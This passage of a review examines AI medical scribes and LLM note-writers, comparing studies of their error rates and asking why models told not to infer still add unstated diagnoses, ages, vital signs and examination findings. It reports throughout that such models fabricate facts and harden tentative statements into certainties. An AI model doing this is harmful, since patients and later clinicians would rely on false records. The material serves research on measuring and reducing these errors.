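Changing the instructions moved 902 candidates from refuted to upheld and none the other way. Changing the model had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the share of notes with an error. An error rate for a scribe therefore means little unless its publisher also explains what the reviewers counted as an error. The 31.3% figure comes from the strict end of the range, and Fox and colleagues do not present either end as the true rate.

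The strict instructions made candidate cases of inference and hardening especially easy to reject. They listed "clinical synonymy" and "justified clinical inference" among the grounds for refuting a candidate, and told the models to refute whenever they were uncertain. This is defensible, since some researchers argue that many of the inferences reviewers flag are valid. But it means a silent inference could survive only if at most one of the two models found a way to defend it.

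The results fit that explanation. One of the twelve readings looked for plans or possibilities that a note had made definite. It produced 552 candidates, of which the reviewers upheld only 25 (4.5%), the lowest share for any type of error. They upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the fabricated facts. A dose either matches the transcript or it doesn't, whereas deciding whether a note is too definite takes judgement. (The table of error types has more hardening findings than this because other readings turned them up as well.)

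The independent clinician also saw four candidates that the models had rated important but refuted, and judged all four to be genuine errors. Each involved inference, hardening or source shift, or a dispute about them:

- In one note, a teaching point about meningitis appeared as an observed rash that did not fade under pressure, although the patient's rash did fade.
- Another gave findings from a skin examination, and the models had defended it on the ground that the consultation was not limited to taking a history.
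- Notes from two products turned a clinician's speculation and a patient's ambiguous "yes" into a confirmed list of current medicines.

The physician author likewise judged all nine refuted candidates in their sample to be genuine. Thirteen candidates is a small number, and the two doctors together accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. Still, their answers suggest that the strict count is too low for errors of this kind.

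### Do other evaluations find the same errors?

Evaluations with different designs have found the same types of addition, and some of the best evidence for unsupported diagnoses comes from doctors using scribes with real patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI drafts and reported hallucinations, defined in the survey as inaccurate information made up by the AI, in 41 (11.5%) and accidental omissions in 64 (18%). Some of the errors they described were diagnoses. One draft included a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence, and another wrongly listed diabetes. There were also errors in medication instructions, such as an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions that became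 "take for one month".

Most of these errors were mild, but the physicians thought 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained one that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The survey probably missed some silent inferences, because the physicians worked without transcripts, typically about four hours after the visit, and only inaccurate information counted as a hallucination. If a draft recorded "angina" for a patient who had described only tightness, a physician who also suspected angina would have had no reason to report it.

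*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an Australian hospital service, where 100 clinicians tried a scribe for 16 weeks in 2024. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% said they had seen hallucinations, and about a fifth of those said they saw them often. The invented material included drug allergies, smoking status, weight and blood pressure. The researchers also reported that the tool sometimes misjudged what a discussion meant, "with a tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features". One doctor wrote that it had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

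That tendency is close to silent inference. If a model infers a diagnosis and then adds its usual features, the result may be more convincing than a random invention because the details fit together. But the survey didn't measure how often this happened. The 47% is a share of the clinicians who responded, each of whom may have seen one bad note or dozens. Clinicians who had noticed problems may also have been more likely to respond.

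Another doctor in the same trial described reading a passage and not knowing whether the events in it had happened. The doctor could not remember the whole consultation and ended up trusting the draft. A survey that relies on clinicians to notice errors would miss any errors accepted this way.

In tests with simulated patients, reviewers can check what each person said, so the results don't depend on memory. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the province's tests of scribes before it approved 20 vendors. Every vendor received the same two recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 products fabricated information. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests. Notes also stated "no masses found" or that the patient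 had anxiety, although nobody discussed either in the recordings.

"No masses found" is a particularly risky addition because it normally means that a clinician felt for a lump and found none, so the next doctor may decide not to check. The assessors also found that 12 products recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. The vendors produced their notes out of the assessors' sight. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but according to the Auditor General of Ontario they could have run the recordings several times, so the results may make the products look better than they are.

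*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) found more source shift in a test of six AI scribes on four simulated consultations. Three of the six put information in the wrong part of the SOAP note, for example by filling in the objective section when nobody had examined the patient. Two of those three still received the top rating, "excellent", for the overall accuracy and quality of their notes. General quality scores therefore may not reflect this error, even when reviewers have noticed it.

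Three of the products that Ha and colleagues tested also did the reverse of over-formalisation, replacing precise medical terms with vaguer ones. "Colles fracture", a particular break of the wrist, became "fracture" or even "dog fracture".

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest published rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The work came from Tortus AI, a company that makes a scribe.

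The same errors give a lower rate when counted per sentence than per note. If errors fell at random, a 1.47% chance in each sentence would put at least one hallucination in about 36% of 30-sentence notes. Real errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower that share. The rates of 1.47% of sentences and 31.3% of notes therefore do not necessarily conflict, even before allowing for the different definitions of an error.

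### Do clinicians do the same?

Clinicians also add to and harden what people say. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from the two public collections that supplied most of the consultations in the census. Developers often use these notes as the correct answer when they test a scribe. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies and the American notes 7.1, even though the auditing instructions ruled out penalising valid paraphrase.

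Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the British notes. Outright errors were the next most common, followed by uncertain statements recorded as certain. In one case, a clinician's remark "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. The clinician may later have felt sure enough to drop "I think", but a reader of the note would not know there had been any doubt.

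The 100% in this audit and the 31.3% in the census don't show that scribes are more accurate than people, because in the census two models tried to refute every candidate error and rejected nine out of ten. Under the lenient instructions, 96.5% of the scribes' notes had an error, which is close to the figure for clinicians. The census also had no clinician-written notes for the same reviewers to assess. Some of the missing facts may reflect sensible choices, since a good note can leave out things people said.

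A comparison is fairer when the same reviewers assess both kinds of note. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 97 recorded visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's AI scribe wrote one note and a specialist physician wrote another, and two clinical experts scored each note. According to Fox and colleagues, the reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'.

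On those figures, the scribe added unsupported material about one and a half times as often as the physicians did. The physicians' rate is still high, considering that they were writing for a study and had the recordings. Both rates come from a single yes-or-no question, so they don't separate a harmless assumption from an invented diagnosis. All the authors disclosed ties to the vendor, although the result does not favour its product.

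Larger studies have compared the general quality of notes, with conflicting results. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the AI notes scored lower on accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

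In the Australian trial, by contrast, Memon and colleagues gave 18 scribe notes an average of 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes for the same visits 34.6. The scribe notes scored slightly lower on accuracy but higher on thoroughness and organisation. One difference is that the Australian clinicians had written their notes during ordinary clinics, when a busy doctor's notes may well fall short of their best, while the veterans' clinicians wrote theirs specifically for the study. Another difference is that a single senior doctor on the project team scored all the Australian notes.

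Both studies used versions of the same quality scale, which may not be reliable enough to settle the question. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency-department notes in which pairs of raters using the scale barely agreed (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores also cannot show whether people add unsupported material as often as scribes do, because the Australian reviewer scored only the scribe's notes for hallucination (4.83 out of 5).

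Asgari and colleagues report that, after they changed their prompts and the way the system worked, its rates of major errors fell below those that earlier studies had found in human note-taking. But those studies involved different consultations and reviewers, and Fox and colleagues' experiment showed how much a change in reviewing standard alone can affect the measured error rate.

Jordan and colleagues' study of British chest-pain records and Cho and colleagues' study of clinicians' edits also can't show how often people over-formalise, because neither had a record of what the patients said.

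None of the evaluations of scribes asked patients whether the note matched what they had meant. The reviewers relied on a recording, a transcript or the clinician's memory. This gap matters because the dizzy patients in Newman-Toker and colleagues' study often changed their answers when an interviewer put the question differently, so a note can agree with every word of a transcript and still misrepresent the patient.

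### Has anyone counted over-formalisation separately?

None of the studies cited here reports how often a clinical term goes beyond what the patient's words support. Their error categories either spread these cases across several types or leave them out. If "dizzy when I stand up" became "orthostatic hypotension", one reviewer might call it a hallucination, another a correct medical synonym, and a third an examination finding recorded without an examination. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study would have reported it only if they thought it was inaccurate.

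Ha and colleagues included medical terminology in their list of possible errors, but their examples are of terms that became too vague. Fox and colleagues say they deliberately did not search for errors in drug and code terminology, because checking these properly would have required standard medical vocabularies that their method did not use. They count that category as unmeasured and warn readers not to assume it had zero errors.

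Their other readings could still have flagged an over-formalised symptom or diagnosis as a fabricated fact or a possibility made definite. Reviewers instructed to accept synonyms and justified inferences would then have had to confirm the error. Over-formalised terms may therefore be among the 5,280 candidates that the reviewers refuted, or among the 7,780 that the first model proposed but rated too unimportant to send to them.

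## Why does a model told not to infer still infer?

Singh and colleagues had models rewrite patients' accounts as clinical vignettes. Their prompt included the sentence "Do not add, infer or interpret anything that is not in the narrative", but the models added things anyway. Although the researchers designed the experiment to answer a different question, it is the closest published test of an obvious remedy, telling the model not to infer anything.

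### What the models added

Singh and colleagues took 1,000 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and had a language model retell each case in three voices. The clinical voice sounds like a doctor's summary. The socioeconomic voice sounds like a patient under strain from money and work, and the cultural voice like a patient who draws on family, tradition and metaphor. In one case, a shopkeeper has increasing trouble finding words. The clinical version calls this "progressive anomia". In the socioeconomic version he says "Words just don't come to me", and in the cultural version he says the names of common things "hide from my tongue like shy birds".

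Eleven of the twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, could produce usable rewrites and answer from them.

| | Clinical voice | Socioeconomic voice | Cultural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the account itself | 64.5% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
| Correct answers from the rewrite | 63.3% | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| Rewrites with an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose | 8% | 29% | 19% |
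| Clinical facts the rewrite kept | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| Clinically relevant additions per rewrite | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Rewriting halved the accuracy penalty for patients who did not sound clinical, from 9.8 percentage points to 4.7. An instruction to ignore the way patients describe their symptoms removed only 14% of the penalty. The shopkeeper has a form of dementia called Pick's disease. In the cultural voice, he says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", but eight of the eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. When the models answered from their own rewrites, eight chose Pick's disease.

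When the models rewrote the two non-clinical voices, they invented details. In 34% of these rewrites, they stated a numerical age that the account did not give, and the typical error was eight years. They also often added stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". The share of these rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

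About half of the non-clinical accounts gave no numerical age. If all the invented ages came from that half, the models made up an age in roughly seven out of ten of those accounts. This estimate is rough because some of those patients gave their age in words or hinted at it.

The models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the patients were synthetic. An LLM auditor produced the last two rows of the table, and no clinician checked them. The figures for ages and measurements are more reliable because a fixed program compared all 33,000 rewrites with the accounts. The main limitation is that Singh and colleagues did not test the rewriting prompt without the ban. The models added things despite the ban, but they might have added even more without it.

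### Choosing a term already takes judgement

One explanation is that the instruction "do not infer" does not make clear what counts as inference. To put a patient's words into medical terms, the model has to decide what those words mean, and the rewriting prompt asked for "standard medical terminology" a few lines before it forbade interpretation.

The shopkeeper's case shows how easily a medical term can imply more than the original facts support. In the original examination question, he has accused a customer of using black magic on his shop and has trouble managing his finances. In the clinical retelling, this became "paranoid ideation" and "executive dysfunction". Whether the accusation is paranoid depends partly on whether the people around him also believe in black magic, information the question does not include. An automatic auditor passed the retelling because it checked only that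 every original fact was still there.

Even models with the same instructions disagree about what counts as an addition. Singh and colleagues asked three versions of Gemini to list what each retelling added to the original question, ignore differences in wording, and flag anything that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The three versions flagged at least one addition in 23%, 38% and 61% of the retellings in the clinical voice. Some of that disagreement is about which additions matter, but a model writing a note has to make similar decisions with less guidance.

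Researchers who want consistent verdicts from LLM judges have to spell out many cases. In one example that Fox and colleagues wrote for their judges, "dyspnea" is an acceptable paraphrase of "shortness of breath", and so is "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs" where the doctor said only "Heart sounds clear". Most clinicians would probably agree, but the note then lists three specific negatives that the doctor never mentioned.

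The judging rules in *ASCRIBE* (2026), a project on notes from Thai consultations, are stricter and longer. A judge may accept the patient's sex if the patient's own speech makes it clear, but not based on the doctor's speech. It may not assume that a patient is still taking a medicine because nobody stopped it, or that a symptom is absent because nobody mentioned it. It may accept the name of a drug class only if the conversation makes clear which class the speaker meant. A model told only "do not infer" has to decide all of these cases itself.

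Developers sometimes ask for inference without noticing. In another part of their experiment, Singh and colleagues told models to extract only "objective clinical facts" into a form, but also to replace a patient's informal name for an inhaler with "inhaler [type if inferrable]".

The boundary between rewording and inferring is unclear, which could easily explain why a model writes "paranoid ideation" or "angina". An unclear boundary cannot explain an invented blood pressure, because no reasonable reading of "do not add" permits one. Nobody has tested whether a longer set of rules would make models infer less.

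### Details that notes usually contain

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Clinical notes usually give an age, vital signs and allergies, so a model trained on many of them may supply these details even when the patient has not.

The format that Singh and colleagues asked for makes this especially likely. They told the models to write a vignette "the way a USMLE case is written". Questions in the USMLE, the US medical licensing examination, typically open with a phrase like "A 53-year-old man", and the researchers had selected only questions that opened with an age. They also told the models to give an approximate age as the patient had given it. A vignette with no age, or with "in his fifties", would follow the prompt but look unlike almost every USMLE case.

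The additions fit this explanation. About 30% of the clinically relevant additions in the non-clinical rewrites were stock negatives, and another 12% to 20% were an age or sex. Also, 12% of the invented values matched the original examination question, which suggests that the models sometimes remembered the case from training. But the non-clinical accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and harder to restate, so missing details may not be the only reason models invented more when rewriting them.

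To show that training causes the additions, someone would have to change the training and see whether the additions changed. The nearest evidence concerns layout. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a small model that was trained further on a set of clinical notes. The prompt asked for headings such as "Subjective", but the model wrote "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250 notes, as in its training notes. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) used the requested headings in all 248 of its notes. The small model's training overrode the instruction about headings, but it is a guess that the same happens with clinical content.

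*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result in programming. Models almost always followed rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but followed rules that went against it 9.3 percentage points less often.

### Templates with gaps to fill

A template can create the same pressure independently of training. If a note has a "Physical Examination" heading, the model must either fill it in or leave it empty. This may be why some commercial scribes described an examination after a telephone call.

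However, a model can mark missing information instead of inventing it. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, the frontier model wrote placeholders such as "Past Medical History: Not documented" an average of 3.44 times per note. The small model, whose training notes used a different format, never wrote any. A template is presumably safer when the model has an accepted way to mark a detail as missing and can use it.

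Singh and colleagues came close to testing whether letting a model leave a value blank reduces invention. Their extraction form told models to enter "null" for a missing value, while the prose rewrite had no equivalent. The models answered 7.1 percentage points less accurately from the form, which had lost more of the patient's facts. But the researchers audited the forms only for lost facts and did not count invented values.

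### Does formal language itself add things?

Models also add unsupported claims when the source text is already in professional language. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three open models of about eight billion parameters to paraphrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised US hospital records. The prompt asked for high-quality English "as in clinical notes written by medical professionals" and did not forbid inference.

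To check the results, the researchers used Gemini to break 25 notes and their paraphrases into separate facts and judge which facts in each version the other entailed. The original notes supported 90.3% of the claims in Llama's paraphrases and 97.2% of those in Mistral's. The paraphrases omitted facts much more often than they added unsupported ones. Llama's kept only 58.7% of the original facts, and Mistral's kept 81.2%.

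Several of the unsupported claims were silent inferences. One paraphrase stated that a scan had confirmed an infarction (an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood), although the original supported only a likely one. Another changed a blood test for iron binding into treatment with iron supplements. A third presented as fact a patient's own report that he had no symptoms from low blood sugar, although the original note described symptoms.

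Liu and colleagues also used software to match words in about 6,000 notes to concepts in a medical database. Among the types of concept that changed most, the paraphrases tended to gain natural phenomena or processes and clinical attributes, and to lose body spaces and junctions, mental processes and medical devices. The researchers concluded that the models often replaced specialist terms with more general ones, which is nearly the opposite of over-formalisation. But these counts do not measure errors, because a harmless change of wording can also make the software detect a new concept.

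A further comparison gives some direct evidence that models fill gaps. The researchers had the models paraphrase five long notes in chunks of about 150 words instead of whole. Llama then kept far more of the facts (79.4%, up from 30.9%), but the share of its claims that the original did not support rose from 9.6% to 13.2%. Mistral's unsupported share also rose, from 4.1% to 6.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were supplying plausible context that they could not see. The sample is very small, but the model and the text stayed the same while the available context changed.

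The researchers also tried other prompts, including one that asked for "strictly formal clinical documentation language" and one that asked for simpler English. The wording of the paraphrases varied greatly between prompts. Prediction software trained on the different versions performed about equally well, so the main clinical information probably survived in all of them. But the researchers did not separately check the facts in the formal version, and prediction software can perform well on notes that contain a few false statements. Their results therefore don't show whether asking for formal language makes a model infer more.

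### Does forbidding something make it likelier?

Some developers suspect that a ban can backfire because it puts the forbidden idea into the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on 2,500 questions that each had one natural answer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was told to complete a sentence such as "The capital of France is" with one word, without using "Paris".

Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the natural answer when nothing forbade it, and called this probability P₀. He then sampled 16 answers to each question under the ban. When P₀ was below 0.2, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of the answers. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, it appeared in 44%. A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers estimates the probability of a violation as:

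p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have chosen, 17% for one it would have chosen half the time, and 45% for one it was certain to choose. The ban therefore works worst for the words the model is most likely to use, which are the ones for which it matters most. If clinical terms behave the same way, the diagnosis that a patient's story most strongly suggests will be the hardest to keep out of the note.

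There is less support for the idea that naming the word causes the failure. The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in about 16% of all questions, including 27% of those where the model's most likely answer broke the ban and 13% of those where it complied. In most failures, the ban either lowered the probability too little or barely changed it. Another supposed sign of backfiring, that the model gives more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", was slightly more common when the model complied. An earlier version of the paper left out that comparison, and Rana reran every experiment to correct this and several technical errors.

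Models obey bans much better when they have another way to say something. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, using 194 cards from the board game. Players describe a word without using a set of related words. The prompt listed these related words and also forbade any word with the same root. If naming words generally made models more likely to use them, the list should have increased violations.

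| Model | Obeyed the rule with no ban in the prompt | Obeyed the rule with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |

In reasoning mode, where it works through intermediate steps before answering, gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time. Human players complied 82% to 98% of the time, depending on how long they had to prepare. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) also reports compliance above 90% with most simple bans, such as a ban on commas.

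The two experiments are compatible. Rana's model had to give a single word, and the only good one was forbidden, whereas a Taboo player can describe the word in many ways. Writing a clinical note is more like playing Taboo, because "dizziness on standing" can always replace "orthostatic hypotension". A general instruction not to infer also doesn't name any diagnosis, so it wouldn't make a particular one more likely to appear. Backfiring is therefore a weak explanation for silent inference, though it might matter for a prompt that lists forbidden diagnoses.

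### Do other instructions get in the way?

The ban on inference is usually one instruction among many. The rewriting prompt that Singh and colleagues used contained roughly a dozen.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time. There were 36 kinds of rule, such as an exact number of sentences, a word to include or a word to avoid, and a program scored each one. The strongest models did much better than the rest, but none could reliably follow a long list.

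| Model | Prompts in which it obeyed every rule | Number of rules at which success fell below half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 2 |

Much of the collapse in compliance comes from multiplying probabilities. Vasileva found that breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another, so a model that follows each of k rules with probability p follows all of them with a probability of roughly pᵏ. At 95% per rule, it would follow all twelve 54% of the time. Across the 15 models, the actual figures with eight rules were 41% for each rule and 5.7% for all eight.

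For silent inference, what matters is whether the model obeys one particular rule when it has others to follow. On average, each additional rule reduced compliance with any single rule to about 92% of its previous level, but the effect varied widely. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and kept 89% of that rate with eight or more rules. Compliance fell fastest for rules that a model has to track throughout its answer, such as never using the same word twice.

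A ban on inference seems closer to the rules that apply throughout a text, since a model could break it in any phrase of the note. This is only an analogy, because Vasileva deliberately left out rules about meaning, which a program could not score. Some of the failures also came from the set-up. For example, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it was allowed a longer output.

Instructions can also conflict. Vasileva included some impossible prompts, such as one that forbade the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to favour including the word over avoiding the letter. "Give the patient's age" and "add nothing" can conflict in a similar way when the patient has not mentioned an age, although the model can obey both by leaving the age out. A tendency to follow the more concrete request could explain the invented ages in Singh and colleagues' experiment,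 but nobody has tested whether they disappear when the request for an age is removed.

### Why a banned word is easier to enforce than a banned inference

A program needs no medical knowledge to find the word "angina" in a note, or even to stop a model from writing it. Candussio and colleagues blocked their Taboo words by setting the probability of every forbidden word fragment to zero at each step of writing, which raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5%. But this method can block too much. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", and because the phrase contains the common words "per" and "la", the program blocked 2,171 fragments, including parts of unrelated words.

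A program cannot enforce a ban on inference by looking at the note alone, because the same term can be faithful in one note and wrong in another. "Angina" is an inference if the patient says only that their chest goes tight, but it is accurate, at least as a report of what the cardiologist said, if the patient says, "My cardiologist told me I have angina". A blocklist would remove the accurate report and still let through "chest tightness caused by her heart". To tell reports from inferences, a checker has to compare the note with everything said in the consultation and decide whether it entails the claim. This takes the same medical knowledge and judgement that the model needed to write the note correctly.

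Even in Taboo, the models had more trouble when the rule went beyond exact words. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b never used the forbidden words themselves, and all its violations of the listed rule were other words from the same root.

A program can still check parts of a ban on inference. Singh and colleagues' program found invented ages and measurements by looking for numbers that were not in the account. Some designs add a requirement that a program can check. For example, *AegisVox* (2026) instructs GPT-5.4 never to infer missing diagnoses and to copy a supporting quotation for every item in the note. A program can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the item.

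### Tests of frontier models

No published experiment appears to have counted the inferences in a current frontier model's notes on the same consultations with and without a "do not infer" instruction. The nearest is Faisal's *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 and two other models wrote SOAP notes from 326 conversations. The prompt told them not to infer, guess or add normal examination findings.

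Faisal tested whether reasoning improved the notes and found that it made GPT-5.4's worse. Two LLM judges scored the notes from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coverage, hallucination, safety and organisation. When GPT-5.4 used reasoning without an example note to imitate, one judge's score fell by 0.8 points and the other's by 1.1. Its notes also became less similar to the reference notes in all three collections of conversations.

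In Taboo, by contrast, reasoning helped a model obey the rules. Reasoning may help a model check for a forbidden word but also give it more opportunity to work out an unrequested diagnosis. Faisal's overall scores can't show whether this happened, because a note can also lose points for missing facts or poor organisation. Every version of his prompt included the ban on inference, so his results can't show what effect the ban had.

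Results from small models are a poor guide to what a frontier model would do. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, Ministral 8B invented details almost eight times as often as Gemma 3 12B under the same prompt. Gemma's rate was 5%, so even a fairly small model can mostly avoid inventing details, at least the kinds that a program can count. Error counts from commercial scribes are also a poor guide, because the researchers did not control the instructions that those products gave their models.

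## When does an inference belong in a note, and who may make it?

A note without inference would be of little use to the next doctor. The assessment is by definition a clinician's conclusion, and much of the plan makes sense only to a reader who knows the assessment. The dispute is about conclusions that nobody voiced during the consultation. Some developers want software to write them down, whereas the rules for coding drug side effects forbid coders to add them.

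### The case for inference

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a note requires interpretation, so a checker that accepts only a transcript restated in medical terms will report errors that aren't there. They work for Augnito, which makes an AI scribe and would benefit from a lower error count. Their argument is still worth considering, because the consultation they print supports it well.

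A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. It rises into his chest, and antacids help only briefly. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, not always with food. The doctor finds tenderness, stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug that reduces stomach acid and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis. A note with only the symptoms and the orders would leave the next reader to work out what the doctor suspected. Adding "peptic ulcer disease" (PUD), an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper bowel, connects the symptoms to the orders.

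They warn that if a judge treats every unspoken conclusion as a hallucination, developers who rely on its error counts will train or instruct their models to stop drawing conclusions, and the notes will match the transcript but leave out things a doctor needs. The same patient once had a rash from penicillin. Standard treatment for *H. pylori* includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, so the model's note plans a "non-penicillin regimen" if the test is positive. Nobody said that in the consultation, so a literal judge flagged the line as a hallucination, but deleting it would remove a useful warning.

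To separate good inferences from bad ones, Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers, the second of which has two parts.

| Tier | What was said | What the note has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Brand and generic names | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
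| 3. Inference | Burning upper-abdominal pain, antacid use | Likely PUD | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | An alcohol-related claim | Hallucinated |

The hard cases fall between tiers 3 and 4, and the table's examples do little to clarify them. Recording a family history of diabetes for a patient who reports no family history is a contradiction, so that example could equally illustrate tier 5. The table has no example of a plausible but unjustified diagnosis.

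For their experiment, Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised consultations. They then had an LLM judge check the claims in each note under two sets of instructions. The first set told it to mark as hallucinated anything "not directly stated in the conversation". The second told it to accept paraphrases, medical equivalents and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". This second judge could also look up terms in a knowledge base built from SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and lists of drug names. It took each claim through five steps:

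1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from all four parts of the note for a mention, synonym or paraphrase.
3. If there is one, accept the claim and stop.
4. If there isn't, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a "terminology upgrade", and accept it if so.
5. Otherwise call it a hallucination and give the reason.

Some claims were supposed to fail in every case, including a specific drug or dose with no basis in the facts, a diagnosis the symptoms could not suggest, a test nobody had mentioned, and anything that contradicted the conversation.

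The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the second set, compared with 10.4% from human annotation. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of what the judge flagged under the literal instructions was sound clinical writing.

### How strong is that evidence?

Part of the fall is clearly justified. The literal judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called his blood-pressure tablet Zestril, a brand of the same drug. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" because the word in the transcript was "vomiting". Both substitutions pass the containment test. But the second judge accepted evidence from other parts of the conversation and unspoken diagnoses as well as synonyms, and the paper has no separate count for each. Synonyms may account for most of the 26-point fall, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about inference. Fox and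 colleagues' strict and lenient reviewers had already shown how much instructions alone can change such a count.

The human figure is hard to interpret. Vachhani and colleagues refer to "human annotators" and "trained clinicians" in the plural, but don't say how many there were, what instructions they had or how often they agreed. The only person they name as checking the notes is a doctor, Nikhil Saldanha, whom they thank for "manual verification". They attribute the 1.3-point gap between the judge and the humans to normal variation between annotators, but don't report measuring that variation. Similar averages also don't mean that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims. In a note with 100 claims, the judge could flag nine and a doctor could flag ten others.

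The judge's instructions describe hallucination as a verdict of last resort, and the five steps put that into practice. None of the steps requires the judge to check whether a different diagnosis would fit equally well. Burning pain in the upper abdomen with some relief from antacids also fits acid reflux, inflammation of the stomach lining and functional dyspepsia, which is indigestion with no visible cause. A clinician could reasonably suspect any of these, so the judge would presumably accept four notes that each gave the same man a different diagnosis. The judge tests whether somebody could defend the conclusion, not whether this doctor reached it, which is what a reader of the note wants to know.

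The assessment in the sample note also leaves out the word "likely". It begins "Peptic ulcer disease", where the table of tiers has "Likely PUD". The judge accepted both the diagnosis and the explanation that ibuprofen had caused the ulcer, although the doctor had only ordered a test.

Other lines in the sample note go further than the transcript, and they are the kind of thing a tolerant judge lets through:

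- The man said he had smoked "for about fifteen years". The note has a "15 pack-year history", a measure that multiplies years of smoking by packs per day, so it is right only if he smoked exactly one pack a day. He never said how much he smoked. At two packs a day the figure would be 30, and American guidelines use a threshold of 20 when deciding whom to screen for lung cancer.
- The examination section opens with "Alert, in no acute distress". The judge was to accept such phrases if the patient's vital signs were normal, and it accepted this one on that ground. The transcript has no vital signs.
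- The plan includes a possible referral to a stomach specialist. The doctor did not mention one, but the judge accepted it because clinical guidelines recommend it if treatment fails.

Vachhani and colleagues defend plan entries of the last kind more generally. They say the literal judge was wrong to flag an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, in a patient with classic symptoms. If the doctor ordered no test, the entry is a false record of what the doctor did, even though the test is sensible advice. It also seems to break their own rule about tests that nobody mentioned. The assessors in Ontario counted unmentioned blood tests as fabrications.

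Vachhani and colleagues offer two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, to show that the second judge still catches real fabrications. Neither claim appears in the sample note they print, and the two examples do little to show whether the judge catches the fabrications that models actually produce.

So the paper gives good reason to reject a very literal checker, which few clinicians would want. It does not show that software may put an unspoken diagnosis into a doctor's assessment without marking it as an inference.

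### The rule for coding side effects

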